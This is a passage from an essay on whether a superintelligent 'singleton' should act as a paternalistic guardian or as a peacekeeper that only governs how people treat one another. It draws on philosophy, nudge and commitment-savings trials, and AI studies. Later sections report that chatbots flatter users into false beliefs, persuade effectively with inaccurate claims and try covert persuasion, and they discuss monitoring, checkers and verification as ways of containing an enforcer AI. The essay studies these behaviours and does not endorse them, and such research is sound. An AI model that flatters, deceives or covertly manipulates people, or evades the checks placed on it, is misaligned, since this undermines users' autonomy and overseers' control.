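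Sen objected that the lewd man couldn't be sure the prude would read the book. A singleton could check, but only by watching the prude read, which would intrude on the private life it is meant to protect. Sen also objected that Gibbard always sacrifices what people want for themselves to what they want for others. Chang replies that this happens only when people themselves care more about what the other person does. Sen also thought that people who value minding their own business might refuse the deal even if it would make them both happier. This isn't a problem for an interaction-only singleton, which can let them refuse. Sen later agreed that people should in general be able to trade rights of this kind.

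Alternatively, a singleton that weighed people's wishes could leave out their wishes about other people's lives. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed something like this for utilitarians, but Chang thinks he would leave out too much. Suppose a woman lives frugally so that others can have more. If the singleton gave her reason no weight, it would see her frugality as a mistake and have grounds to make her spend more on herself. Chang would leave out only wishes about how other people should live. Moral wishes about one's own life, such as a wish not to come across pornography in the street, would still count.

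This gives the interaction-only rule a usable test. The mother's horror at her son's operation doesn't count because it is about his life, whereas a neighbour's wish to sleep through the night counts because it is about the neighbour's own life. But the mother might say that she wants a son who visits her, which is partly a wish about her own life. To leave the son free, the rule has to add that she has no right to his company.

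### Boundaries made of information

In a 2022 series of LessWrong posts, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to define the line between agents mathematically. He thought utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, lacked the concept of a boundary. He had in mind boundaries such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders.

Critch divides the world into four parts. V is the inside of an agent. A is its active boundary, through which it acts on the world, and P is its passive boundary, through which the world acts on it. E is everything else. For a human being, the muscles and voice belong roughly to A and the eyes and ears to P. With a perfect boundary, the outside world could affect the inside only by way of P. Critch measures how far a real boundary falls short with a quantity he calls infiltration,

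I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

where a prime marks the next moment. The formula gives the amount that knowing about the outside world would help you predict the agent's next state if you already knew everything about the agent, including what was reaching its senses. Leaks in the other direction are exfiltration, I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E).

There is no infiltration when a man laughs at a joke, because the joke came in through his ears, but there is a great deal when a neighbour sends tiny machines through his skull to change his sense of humour. The definition doesn't involve property, law or even human beings, so a singleton could apply it to uploaded people or aliens.

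Critch's measure isn't enough by itself, though. Brain surgery crosses the boundary just as much when the patient has asked for it, so the singleton would still need a rule about consent. The measure also wouldn't detect any violation by an AI that could talk anyone into anything, because the AI would influence people only through what they hear. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, imagine an AI that could work out a person's private thoughts from public behaviour, and suggest that it might violate privacy "merely by thinking". The measure would miss this too, since the AI would use only what the person had shown publicly. And families, companies and tumours also have boundaries, so somebody has to decide which ones deserve protection.

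### Leaving the paperclip collectors alone

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends boundaries on moral and political grounds in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). Clippy is an imaginary AI, familiar from Yudkowsky's writings, that turns everything into paperclips, including people. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power might in theory be just as deadly, because the atoms in human bodies could be used more efficiently to produce pure pleasure. He thinks decent agents, unlike both, give some weight to what others want, even if their values are quite different.

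Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main interest is making paperclips. They spend their own money on it and stack the boxes neatly in their backyards. A liberal would leave them alone, as he would stamp collectors or Mormons. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do in their own space a "meddling preference". He thinks that a man who woke up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip makers who suffered no pain and felt little joy should mostly let them be, even if he could take over and give them a better life.

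His main reason is that people will always disagree about values. The more kinds of disagreement we let justify force, the more we must accept either constant violence or a world where everyone has the same values. This is a good argument against a guardian that wants to improve everyone's backyard. It is weaker against one that only helps people reach their own goals, as Conly would, because such a guardian doesn't need everyone to agree with it.

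Carlsmith allows exceptions to boundaries. Parents may not torture a child in their own living room with the blinds drawn, and a genocide can justify crossing a national border. He observes that such exceptions often protect another boundary inside the first. An interaction-only singleton could accept these exceptions without becoming a guardian, because they protect the child and the victims from other people.

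He also admits that boundaries alone don't make a good future. Suppose the paperclip lovers grow rich through honest trade and become more powerful than everyone else combined. They never harm anybody, and everyone else keeps an enormous backyard, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, though a very different wrong from killing people and taking their things. He doesn't think liberalism is neutral, either. Somebody has to decide when a thing becomes property, whether wild animals own their territory, and whether the rich may be made to help the poor, and the answers will depend on particular human values.

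### Raising children

A baby can't consent to anything. If the singleton treated everything parents did to their daughter without her consent as an attack, it would have to stop them from cutting her hair, but if it accepted their consent in place of hers, they could do whatever they liked to her. Carlsmith notes that people disagree about how much of a child's life parents should control, though everyone can rule out abuse. The interaction-only rule would need a list of what parents may decide for a child, and an age or test of maturity at which their authority ends.

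The singleton would also have to require some people to act. A baby whom everyone ignores will die, even though nobody has done anything to her. The singleton could say that her parents took on a duty to feed her when they had her. But if they die or run away, someone else has to feed her, and a singleton that finds her a new home is doing more than policing how people treat one another.

Parents also shape the adult whose consent will later count. Suppose a couple could alter their daughter's brain so that she would never doubt their religion. At twenty she thanks them for it. Her gratitude can't settle whether they wronged her, because the alteration produced it. Ordinary religious upbringing can have the same effect, though less reliably. The rule might let parents influence what a child believes but not take away her ability to change her mind. This would permit Sunday school and forbid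 the brain alteration, but it's unclear whether it would allow a sect to keep its children from ever meeting outsiders. Parents who think that losing faith is the worst thing that could happen to their daughter would complain, with some justification, that the singleton was imposing its values on her upbringing.

### Making and copying minds

These problems grow if people can create minds as software. Bostrom and Shulman think companies and governments might create digital minds without the affection that parents usually feel. They favor regulation to stop anyone from creating minds whose lives won't be good enough. It's hard to find a reason to intervene in advance under a bare interaction-only rule, because the only other party doesn't exist yet and so can't refuse.

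One might ask whether the new mind would be glad to exist. Bostrom and Shulman want AIs that can judge their own creation to be likely to approve of it. But they also think people should try not to create a mind that will probably be miserable, even if it would approve, since its maker could have built in the approval. The conscious girlfriend Bradbury described to Yudkowsky in 2001 raised the same problem. The rule would need a minimum standard of welfare that didn't depend on the new mind's own account of its life. A singleton that enforced such a standard would rely on a view of what is good for someone, much as a guardian does.

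Copying causes a different problem because of its speed. If a woman and all her copies each made one new copy a day, then after 33 days there would be

2^33 ≈ 8.6 billion

of her, more than the present population of the Earth. No single copy would do anybody much harm. Together they could win every election and bankrupt any scheme that paid everyone a basic income. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that if people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either give up the simple principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. The singleton would have to judge each act of copying by what would happen if many people did it. It could make all the copies share one vote and one income, but the copies would then grow poorer every day.

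It's also unclear whether a person's promise binds their copy. Suppose the woman wants a copy of herself to do her tax return, and agrees beforehand that the copy will delete itself when it has finished. The copy remembers agreeing, but once the work is done it may want to live. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, just as people today are answerable for what they did years ago. They also warn that an unusually obedient mind could copy itself many times and create a huge exploited underclass. Letting each copy withdraw its consent seems safer, since most people today can quit a job they agreed to take. The rule would have to include that right and specify who must pay for the copy's upkeep after it quits.

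### Cruelty on one's own computer

If a man tortures a conscious program on a computer in his basement, he is harming someone else, so the interaction-only rule already forbids it. Carlsmith, like Bostrom and Shulman, says that owning the computer no more entitles him to do this than owning a house entitles him to abuse his children in it.

Abuse of digital minds on private computers would be hard to detect. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to monitor private computers, and might need something like a child protection service for digital minds. The inspector could be an AI with public code that forgets what it has seen, like those suggested for the 2025 night watchman. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that encryption might still make some things easier to hide. An AI could also create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them there, which they call "mind crime",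 so the inspector might have to look at an AI's private thoughts as well as its files.

The inspector also has to know which programs count as someone. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have equal moral status, whatever they are made of. Applying this principle requires knowing what a program experiences, and people disagree even about animals. Bostrom and Shulman think pigs are more likely than not conscious, while Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky is sceptical that they are. Carlsmith would cautiously extend concern to sophisticated agents with preferences, even if nobody can show that they are conscious.

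A broad standard would protect more minds, but it would also leave people with less privacy. Under it, a man who plays a war game against clever enough computer opponents might be committing a crime. Bostrom and Shulman would let happy digital actors play characters in pain, as human actors do, unless an actor imagined the character in such detail that the character really suffered.

So the rule must also say who counts, and consent can't settle that, because one first has to know whose consent to ask for. The rule also needs limits on what inspectors may report. Bostrom and Shulman mention that laws on gambling, prostitution and drugs might apply inside computers too, once most people live there. An inspector that came in to look for torture could then end up enforcing paternalistic laws.

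### Who gets what nobody owns

Even a singleton that only protects property has to know who owns what, and nobody owns the stars yet. The philosopher John Locke thought that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it. Robert Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He also asks why mixing something you own with something you don't should make you the owner of both, instead of making you lose what you had. His example is pouring his can of tomato juice into the sea.

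Locke added the proviso that a person who takes something must leave "enough and as good" for others. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* contains an argument that this proviso, read strictly, would forbid all permanent private property. Suppose Zoe is the first person to find nothing left worth taking. Yusuf took the last piece, so he made her worse off and shouldn't have taken it. But then Xavier, who took the piece before that, left Yusuf with nothing he could rightly take, so Xavier shouldn't have taken his either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, back to the first.

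Nozick thinks this argument is hasty, because the proviso might only require that others can still use things freely, even if they can no longer own them. That reading would block the argument in the case of pastures and beaches. It seems less helpful for stars, because once someone has used a star's energy, nobody else can. Nozick also notes that private property may make people richer overall, including those who arrive too late to claim anything. Whether these latecomers are worse off depends on what their situation is compared with, which he leaves open.

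The interaction-only rule doesn't settle whether someone may take an unowned star. It could be read as requiring everyone's consent, because other people can no longer use the star, or as requiring none, because nobody owned it. Carlsmith compares rivalry over unclaimed galaxies to two countries racing to settle empty land, which is very different from an invasion. But peaceful settlement can lead to coercion later. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a society with access to space could soon dwarf those without it, and then easily bully them.

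The rule would therefore have to add a way to divide things up at the start. Among the minimum shares that Bostrom and Shulman consider is one quadrillionth of the reachable universe for each person. For 8 billion people this comes to

8 × 10^9 × 10^−15 = 8 × 10^−6,

or less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total. They also consider leaving perhaps a tenth of everything under the control of the people alive now.

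"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" argues that even a small share of resources could satisfy most people. Suppose digital minds that gain far more happiness from the same resources receive 99.99% of everything, and humans receive the rest. Total happiness would be close to its maximum, and an ordinary human might find the result more than 90% as good as humans having everything, because the remaining 0.01% would still be a vast fortune. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum would therefore take a fairly small share of resources, but this doesn't settle who should get the other 99.99%.

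### When someone has engineered the consent

Under most versions of the interaction-only rule, consent doesn't count if it was obtained by lies or threats. Software minds could make subtler manipulation possible. Suppose a company obtains a copy of a woman's mind and tries a thousand sales pitches on it, resetting the copy each time. It then uses the most successful pitch on her. Every word is true, nobody threatens her, and she signs. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on copies could perfect this kind of attack, which would then work on every other copy of the same mind.

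The company has wronged the copy, if the copy is someone, but the woman's own signature looks valid. To protect her, the rule would have to specify which methods of persuasion cancel consent. One test is whether she would still have signed if she had known how the company found its pitch. That would protect her if the knowledge put her off, but an effective enough pitch might work even on someone who knew. Bostrom and Shulman suggest stricter standards for informed consent, and guardian AIs that would stand between people and very persuasive systems. Such guardians fit the interaction-only rule if people choose their own, but a singleton that assigned one to everyone would be more than a peacekeeper. The singleton's own advice would have to meet the same standard as the company's pitch.

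Changes to a person's motives are harder to judge, since the changed person may not want to change back. For digital minds, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved version could watch the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. If the man who wants permanent bliss were software, he could save a copy of himself on Monday, make the edit, and let the saved copy inspect the result on Friday. The copy would be a better judge than the blissful man, because it would know what the edit was like and could still want something else.

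If the copy was appalled, however, there would be two people with opposite wishes, and reversing the edit would mean altering the blissful man against his will. He could deal with this by agreeing beforehand that his Monday self would have the final say until the end of the month. But if he refused a trial, an interaction-only singleton could insist on one only to check that nobody had manipulated him.

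## How well people choose, and what help does to them

The dispute over whether a superintelligence should be a guardian or only a peacekeeper is partly about facts. Conly thinks people fail to achieve their own aims so often and so predictably that someone else could correct them. Feinberg feared that adults treated as children would become like children. Researchers have tested smaller versions of both claims by studying help from governments, banks and chatbots.

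### How much nudges change

If people often go wrong through inattention or confusion, presenting their options differently should change what many of them do. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units (teams that design and test nudges for governments). The average nudge got an extra 8.7 people in every hundred to do what its designers wanted in the journal trials, and an extra 1.4 in the government trials.

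Using a statistical model, DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70% of this gap comes from selective publication, a problem that small samples make worse. Suppose twenty teams each test a nudge that really adds one point, in trials too small to detect an effect of that size. Most of them find nothing and publish nothing, while one team gets ten points by luck and writes a paper. The nudge units' records include every trial, so they don't have this problem. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the kinds of nudge the two groups tried.

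DellaVigna and Linos also asked academics and practitioners to guess the government results. Most guessed too high, but people who worked on nudges for a living were almost exactly right. This is mildly encouraging for a guardian, because it suggests that a helper who sees the results of its help can learn how much good it does.

A larger collection of studies has prompted a similar argument. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 measured effects of nudging from 212 publications and got an average of 0.43 standard deviations, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). If the outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts the average nudged person ahead of about two thirds of people who weren't nudged. But Data Colada, a blog that checks behavioural science research, notes that letters in the journal that published their analysis put the average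 much lower after correcting for publication bias, perhaps as low as zero.

The average effect of nudges is probably above zero, since the government trials found a small average gain and had no unpublished failures to correct for. Data Colada makes a more basic objection, that the studies are too different for their average to mean anything. For example, a reminder letter and a new pension default (the option people get if they do nothing) are both called nudges but have little else in common. Changing the default is one of the few nudges that even sceptics expect to have large and consistent effects.

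None of these numbers directly measures how badly people choose. The trials mostly measured how many people did what the designers wanted, and someone who ignores a reminder may have forgotten or may not want the thing. Small effects also don't weaken Conly's case for bans, which is that gentler methods often fail. They are more of a problem for a singleton that hoped to rely on nudges. For example, listing the reversible brain edit first would probably dissuade few people from choosing the permanent one.

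### Betting on yourself

To show that people fail at their own aims, a researcher has to know what those aims are. Commitment contracts help because the people who sign them say what they want and stake something on it.

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial with 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. A bank's marketers approached smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account. A smoker who opened one deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got everything back without interest. If he failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it all to charity.

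Of the 781, 73% said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives, and 54% said they would stop within six months. Only 83 of the 781, or 11%, signed. The signers put in about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income and about what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. Two thirds of the signers still failed the test.

The offer still seems to have helped. A year after the start, when nobody had any money at stake, the researchers gave the smokers a surprise test. Those who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, an increase of more than a third. The researchers offered another 603 smokers pocket-sized cards with pictures of harms such as blackened lungs and bad teeth. Nearly all of them took a card, but only 6% reported actively using it a year later, and Giné and colleagues found little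 sign that the cards helped anyone quit. Mill would have society warn people and then leave them alone, but warnings did very little for these smokers.

It is less clear that the contract itself helped people quit. In the last and largest round of the trial, 515 smokers got the offer. Assuming that everyone the researchers couldn't test was still smoking, about 59 had quit after a year, 15 more than expected from the control group's rate. Only 9 of the 49 people who signed had quit, so at least 6 of the 15 extra quitters never signed. They may have been due to chance, since the difference in this round was not statistically significant. Giné and colleagues also suggest that just hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more possible.

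The same bank had earlier tried a milder contract, which Ashraf, Karlan and Yin describe in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*. The bank offered 710 clients an account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its only special feature. Clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) accepted, and nearly half of those were saving for Christmas, a birthday or another celebration.

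After a year, average savings in the group chosen to be offered a commitment savings account had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, a gain equal to 81% of their starting savings. But J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that only about half of those who opened an account ever made another deposit, and estimates that the account helped about a tenth of the whole group chosen to save more. After two and a half years the gain had fallen to 33% and was no longer statistically significant.

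J-PAL also reports that the account gave women more say in household decisions, perhaps because a woman whose money is locked away can refuse her relatives more easily. This result counts against the assumption that removing an option makes a person less free, though each woman had chosen the restriction herself.

People aren't always good at choosing their own restraints. A later Philippine trial gave everyone a free ordinary account, then offered some of them a commitment. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* reports that 42% accepted a limit on withdrawals and 27% accepted a plan of regular instalments. Offering the instalment plan raised average savings by 429 pesos, about three days' wages. But the trial's research paper, also titled *When Commitment Fails*, suggests that people who only partly understand their lack of self-control choose penalties too weak to hold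 them, then default and pay the penalty. Those who understand it fully are slower to sign but choose better contracts.

Richer and better educated people show a similar pattern. Giné and colleagues cite an experiment in which 37 of 51 business students chose to set themselves binding deadlines. The deadlines improved their work, but the students didn't always pick the best ones. Ashraf and colleagues mention an American pension plan that let employees promise part of their future pay rises to savings. Those who joined raised their saving from 3.5% to 13.6% of their income in 40 months, although they could have cancelled at any time. They had chosen to join, so some might have saved more anyway.

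So Conly is right about some people. Many smokers want to stop and don't, and even those who bet that they will quit usually lose. A guardian that knew each person well could, without overriding anybody, offer them a contract that suited them, with a strong enough penalty. This would probably work better than what they would choose alone.

The trials offer less support for overriding the people who refuse. In most of these trials the majority refused, and pride like Phaethon's in *The Golden Age* is only one possible reason. A labourer may not want to hand a tenth of his income to a stranger from a bank. A smoker who tells a marketer that he will quit may just be giving the expected answer. But the smokers who signed were more likely than those who refused to have been avoiding places that tempted them, and less likely to smell of cigarettes, which suggests that the people with the worst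 problem tend not to sign. We can't tell these cases apart from a survey, but a superintelligence might be able to.

### Asking an AI what to do

The opposite worry is that capable help weakens the person who gets it. Chatbots are the first tools that can advise hundreds of millions of people on almost anything. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an early study of how this advice affects users.

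Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since the researchers couldn't see what people really valued, they mostly looked for conversations that might disempower people in these ways.

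The severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 could have badly distorted someone's beliefs, usually because the chatbot enthusiastically agreed with them. In about one in 2,100, the user left moral judgements entirely to the chatbot, and in about one in 6,000, they did the same with decisions and actions. Severe dependence, where people said things like "I can't get through my day without you", appeared in one conversation in 2,500. Milder problems were much more common, especially in personal matters. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

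These people asked Claude what to do, or what to write to a girlfriend, and Claude told them. Most were not manipulated. Some came back for each new message, and Claude also told them how many hours to wait before sending it. About one conversation in 5,500 contained signs that someone had acted on such advice against their own values, and some users later wrote that the message they had sent "wasn't me".

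A singleton that simply does what people ask, like the Sysop, would presumably write a man's love letters too. It might first ask him what he wanted to say, but coaching him when he had asked for a finished letter would already be a little paternalistic.

Asking people whether they liked the help wouldn't be enough either. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to ordinary ones. Anthropic found that ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted on the chatbot's judgements or scripts in ways that didn't fit their values. But if the chatbot had misled them about the facts, ratings stayed high even after they had acted on the false belief. Sharma and colleagues add that a model trained to predict which answers people would find helpful, honest and harmless sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher.

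The study has serious limits. It had no comparison group, and a man without a chatbot might have asked a friend who agreed with him just as eagerly. Claude rated its own conversations, and although more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, the scale had only four levels. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may only mean that different people were leaving ratings.

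The definition itself matters more for a debate about superintelligence. Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. A sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where he wants. By their definition, a helper that told people only the truth and wrote exactly what they would have wanted to write wouldn't disempower them, even if it did nearly everything for them. The study didn't measure the loss in Yudkowsky's example of the AI that tops up your earnings, where your own efforts no longer make a difference.

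### Can people learn from a helper that outdoes them?

One experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people improve by working alongside a better mind, as chess players have by studying with computers.

The main finding was that AI persuaded people better than human experts did. In text conversations lasting about 14 minutes, a human or an AI tried to persuade someone of a position on a British policy question, and that person rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included top finishers in a persuasion tournament with more than a thousand entrants, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional fundraisers. They could win cash prizes, and the debaters helped choose the topics.

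| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims than before. But their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance, and they were still about four points behind the AI.

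The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a human. Normally the AI answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. So the debaters may have had little left to learn, because they already argued about as well per word as the AI did, and nobody can teach them to write that fast.

Eight hours is a short time, and the coaching clearly didn't make anyone worse. But if a helper has an advantage that people can't acquire, practising with the helper won't close the gap, and a guardian that meant to teach people to do without it would succeed only at some things.

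### Persuasion, open and hidden

A singleton that talks people out of their mistakes is the mildest kind of guardian, provided that they remain free to disagree. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, people seemed to keep some of that freedom. Among those who began by opposing the AI's position, about half came to support it and half did not. When the researchers contacted 2,782 people again after five to ten months, the AI's average effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

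More worryingly, people couldn't tell when they were hearing something false. An AI's persuasiveness depended closely on how many checkable claims it made, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims people heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their chat partner had made things up. If people can't spot false claims in a 14-minute chat about British policy, they would be relying on a superintelligence's honesty.

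The effect extends to behavior. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a fundraiser from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence. A few months later, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Many people would call the larger gifts a good result, as would a guardian. Mill might ask whether the donors would have minded knowing that the AI's strategy was chosen because it gets people to give.

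All these people had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an AI tries to persuade people without telling them, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and got 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could bring the subject up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, a single open argument shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations among users who had been given the ordinary chatbot.

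In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden campaign would have changed about 1 vote in 100, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation about 21 in 100. The campaign's main difficulty was finding an opportunity to bring up basic income. After five weeks only a third of the users had heard anything about it from the chatbot, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never heard about it from the chatbot. Most of the rest heard only a passing remark, and people who heard more weren't more persuaded.

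Users were also slightly more likely than others to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have trouble persuading people both effectively and secretly.

This is reassuring about companies but is much weaker evidence about a singleton. The chatbot had to wait for its users to mention money or work, and they could switch to a competitor. A singleton that controlled much of what people read and saw wouldn't have to wait, and nobody could switch. It could also make its argument over many years and through every source a person trusts, which no experiment has tested.

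### How far the evidence stretches

The evidence on persuasion gives a rough minimum. Systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, already beat the best humans available, so a superintelligence could do at least as well if it wanted to. It is harder to say how much better it could do. Going from about 12 checkable claims per conversation to about 37 went with a gain of roughly 4 points. If each further tripling added another 4, a gain of 16 points would take four triplings, or

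37 × 3^4 ≈ 3,000 claims,

and nobody could read that many in 14 minutes. An AI that could talk anyone into anything would therefore need some method other than the one these systems used. It might find one, for instance by modelling each listener closely, and these experiments give no idea how well that would work.

People's ratings of their chatbots give another reason to doubt that voting would restrain a ruler. If people approve of help that replaces their judgement, and only sometimes change their minds after it has gone wrong, a guardian could keep winning votes while making them steadily less able to manage without it. A superintelligence would make fewer of the mistakes that now lead people to regret a chatbot's advice, so the votes might become even less informative.

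No one has studied a lifetime of such help. The longest of these trials followed people for two and a half years, and all the participants were adults who had learned to run their lives before the bank or the chatbot was involved. Feinberg's fear is about people who have never had to run their own lives. The participants could also quit, so the trials can't show what it is like to live under a power one cannot leave, which is what troubles republicans.

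The trials also provide little evidence about the man who wants permanent bliss. The smokers and savers wanted one thing on most days but gave in to something else in the evening, so a guardian could side with what they wanted on most days. The man has wanted bliss all along, so there is no such conflict for a guardian to settle. Two thirds of the smokers who signed were wrong about what they would manage to do over the next six months, which is some reason to doubt anyone's forecast of his own behaviour, but the man's plan doesn't depend on such a forecast because he can't relapse after the operation.

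## Whether a limit on the singleton could be written down and kept

People who had agreed to a peacekeeper would be badly off if it turned into a guardian or a tyrant. Its builders could try to prevent this by listing what it may do, by giving it a goal that rewards it for leaving people their options, or by training it until restraint is part of its character. Researchers have begun to test the second and third approaches on weak systems. The list is the simplest approach, and most proposals for a peacekeeper rely on it.

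### A short list needs a lot of watching

Suppose the list has two items: stop anyone from releasing an engineered virus, and stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence. Neither mentions private life, but the enforcer has to act early, because it can't undo an epidemic and might not survive a rival. It must therefore look for preparations, which usually happen in private and look innocent. A laboratory making a weapon may order much the same equipment as one making a vaccine. A computer training an AI looks, from outside the building, like one forecasting the weather. If the enforcer promised never to look inside homes or encrypted computers, anyone preparing a virus or a rival would work there.

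False alarms make this worse. Suppose 80 of the world's 8 billion people are secretly working on a virus, and the enforcer's first check catches nearly all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It then has

8 × 10^9 × 10^−4 = 800,000

innocent people to examine more closely, or about 10,000 for every guilty one.

The search for rivals also has to widen as computers improve, because people will be able to train a dangerous AI on smaller and smaller machines. The 2025 night watchman would keep improving itself to offset this, and *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests it might pay for the improvements by taking part in the world economy. The enforcer would then be trading with the people it polices and competing with them for some chips and power stations.

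A rule against disabling the enforcer leads to political surveillance, because a legitimate campaign to retire it by the agreed procedure and an illegitimate plot to sabotage it might start at the same meeting. One commenter on the proposal worried that a country could use a superintelligence to disrupt its rival's culture with propaganda. To prevent that, the enforcer would have to monitor what people say to each other and decide which persuasion is legitimate.

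None of this changes what the enforcer may stop people from doing. It could know all about the man who wants permanent bliss and still let him have his operation. But it would already have the knowledge and power a guardian needs, and only the list would keep it from acting as one.

### Who interprets the list?

Even a rule that seems as clear as "prevent invasions" has to be interpreted. If a government sends police officers, but no soldiers, to arrest people on an island it claims, someone has to decide whether that is an invasion.

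OpenAI has had a similar problem with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares it to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case, so governments also need "interpretive machinery". The Model Spec therefore includes worked examples of hard cases, and OpenAI revises it as new ones turn up. OpenAI doesn't expect more intelligent models to make this unnecessary, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which values should give way when they conflict. If a model's only rule were "be helpful and safe", or a singleton's were "keep the peace", people would have nothing specific to debate and the AI would make all the decisions.

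A human court could interpret the singleton's list. A commenter on the night-watchman proposal pointed out that countries can already find fairly impartial judges, but powerful countries have rarely deferred to them. If a singleton enforced the court's rulings, these countries would have to defer, so they would fight hard over who sat on the court. The judges would also depend on the singleton for most of their facts. If the singleton interpreted the list itself, the list would restrain it only as long as it interpreted the list honestly.

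The proposal also suggests dividing the night watchman into parts, so that one system chooses an action, another checks that it is within the rules, and another carries it out. This helps if the parts make different mistakes. If a checker misses one improper action in 100, two independent checkers will both miss only one in 10,000. But two copies of the same checker will tend to miss the same actions, so the second will catch very few that the first missed.

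### What a proof can guarantee

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification, and having a computer check the proof. In 2009 researchers in Australia did this for seL4, the core of an operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had about 200,000. The proof is much stronger than a test because it covers every possible input. But it assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and it couldn't show that the specification was what people needed.

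An AI's behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned in training, and none of them is labelled with a concept such as "invasion". Researchers can prove some narrow facts about such systems, for example that an image classifier's answer won't change if every pixel changes only slightly, but this doesn't show that the answer was right. To prove that a singleton would never coerce anyone, somebody would first have to define coercion mathematically, including what counts as coercing babies, copied minds and people whose consent someone has engineered.

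A more practical plan is to put a small verified program between the AI and its machines. The program could guarantee that no weapon fires unless two separate systems approve it, or that no drone enters a certain area. It couldn't guarantee that a column of trucks the AI reports is really an army. It could also do little about what the AI says to people. An AI that keeps the peace must be able to warn a government that is about to invade its neighbour, and if it persuades people better than any human could, it could use the same channel to influence that government on anything else.

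Even if AI could easily write all the proofs, these gaps would remain, because the proofs are about programs and the danger depends on what happens in the world. Forethought's hope for nightwatchmen that provably stick to a narrow code therefore requires not only better proofs but also a definition of the code precise enough to prove things about, and reliable information about what people are doing.

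### A goal that counts options

An AI might need no list if its own goal gave it a reason to leave people free. The usual starting point is empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. If A is a person's action and S′ is the state of the world afterwards, their empowerment is

max over p(a) of I(A; S′).

Here I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the person's action and the outcome, which is the average number of bits you learn about the outcome by finding out what the person did. It depends on p(a), which describes how often they take each action, so the formula uses the p(a) that makes the mutual information largest.

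Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If she uses each door equally often, you can work out which of the four rooms she is in from the door she chose, so her empowerment is log2 4 = 2 bits. If someone locks two of the doors, her empowerment falls to 1 bit. If a guard takes her to the same room whichever door she picks, it is zero.

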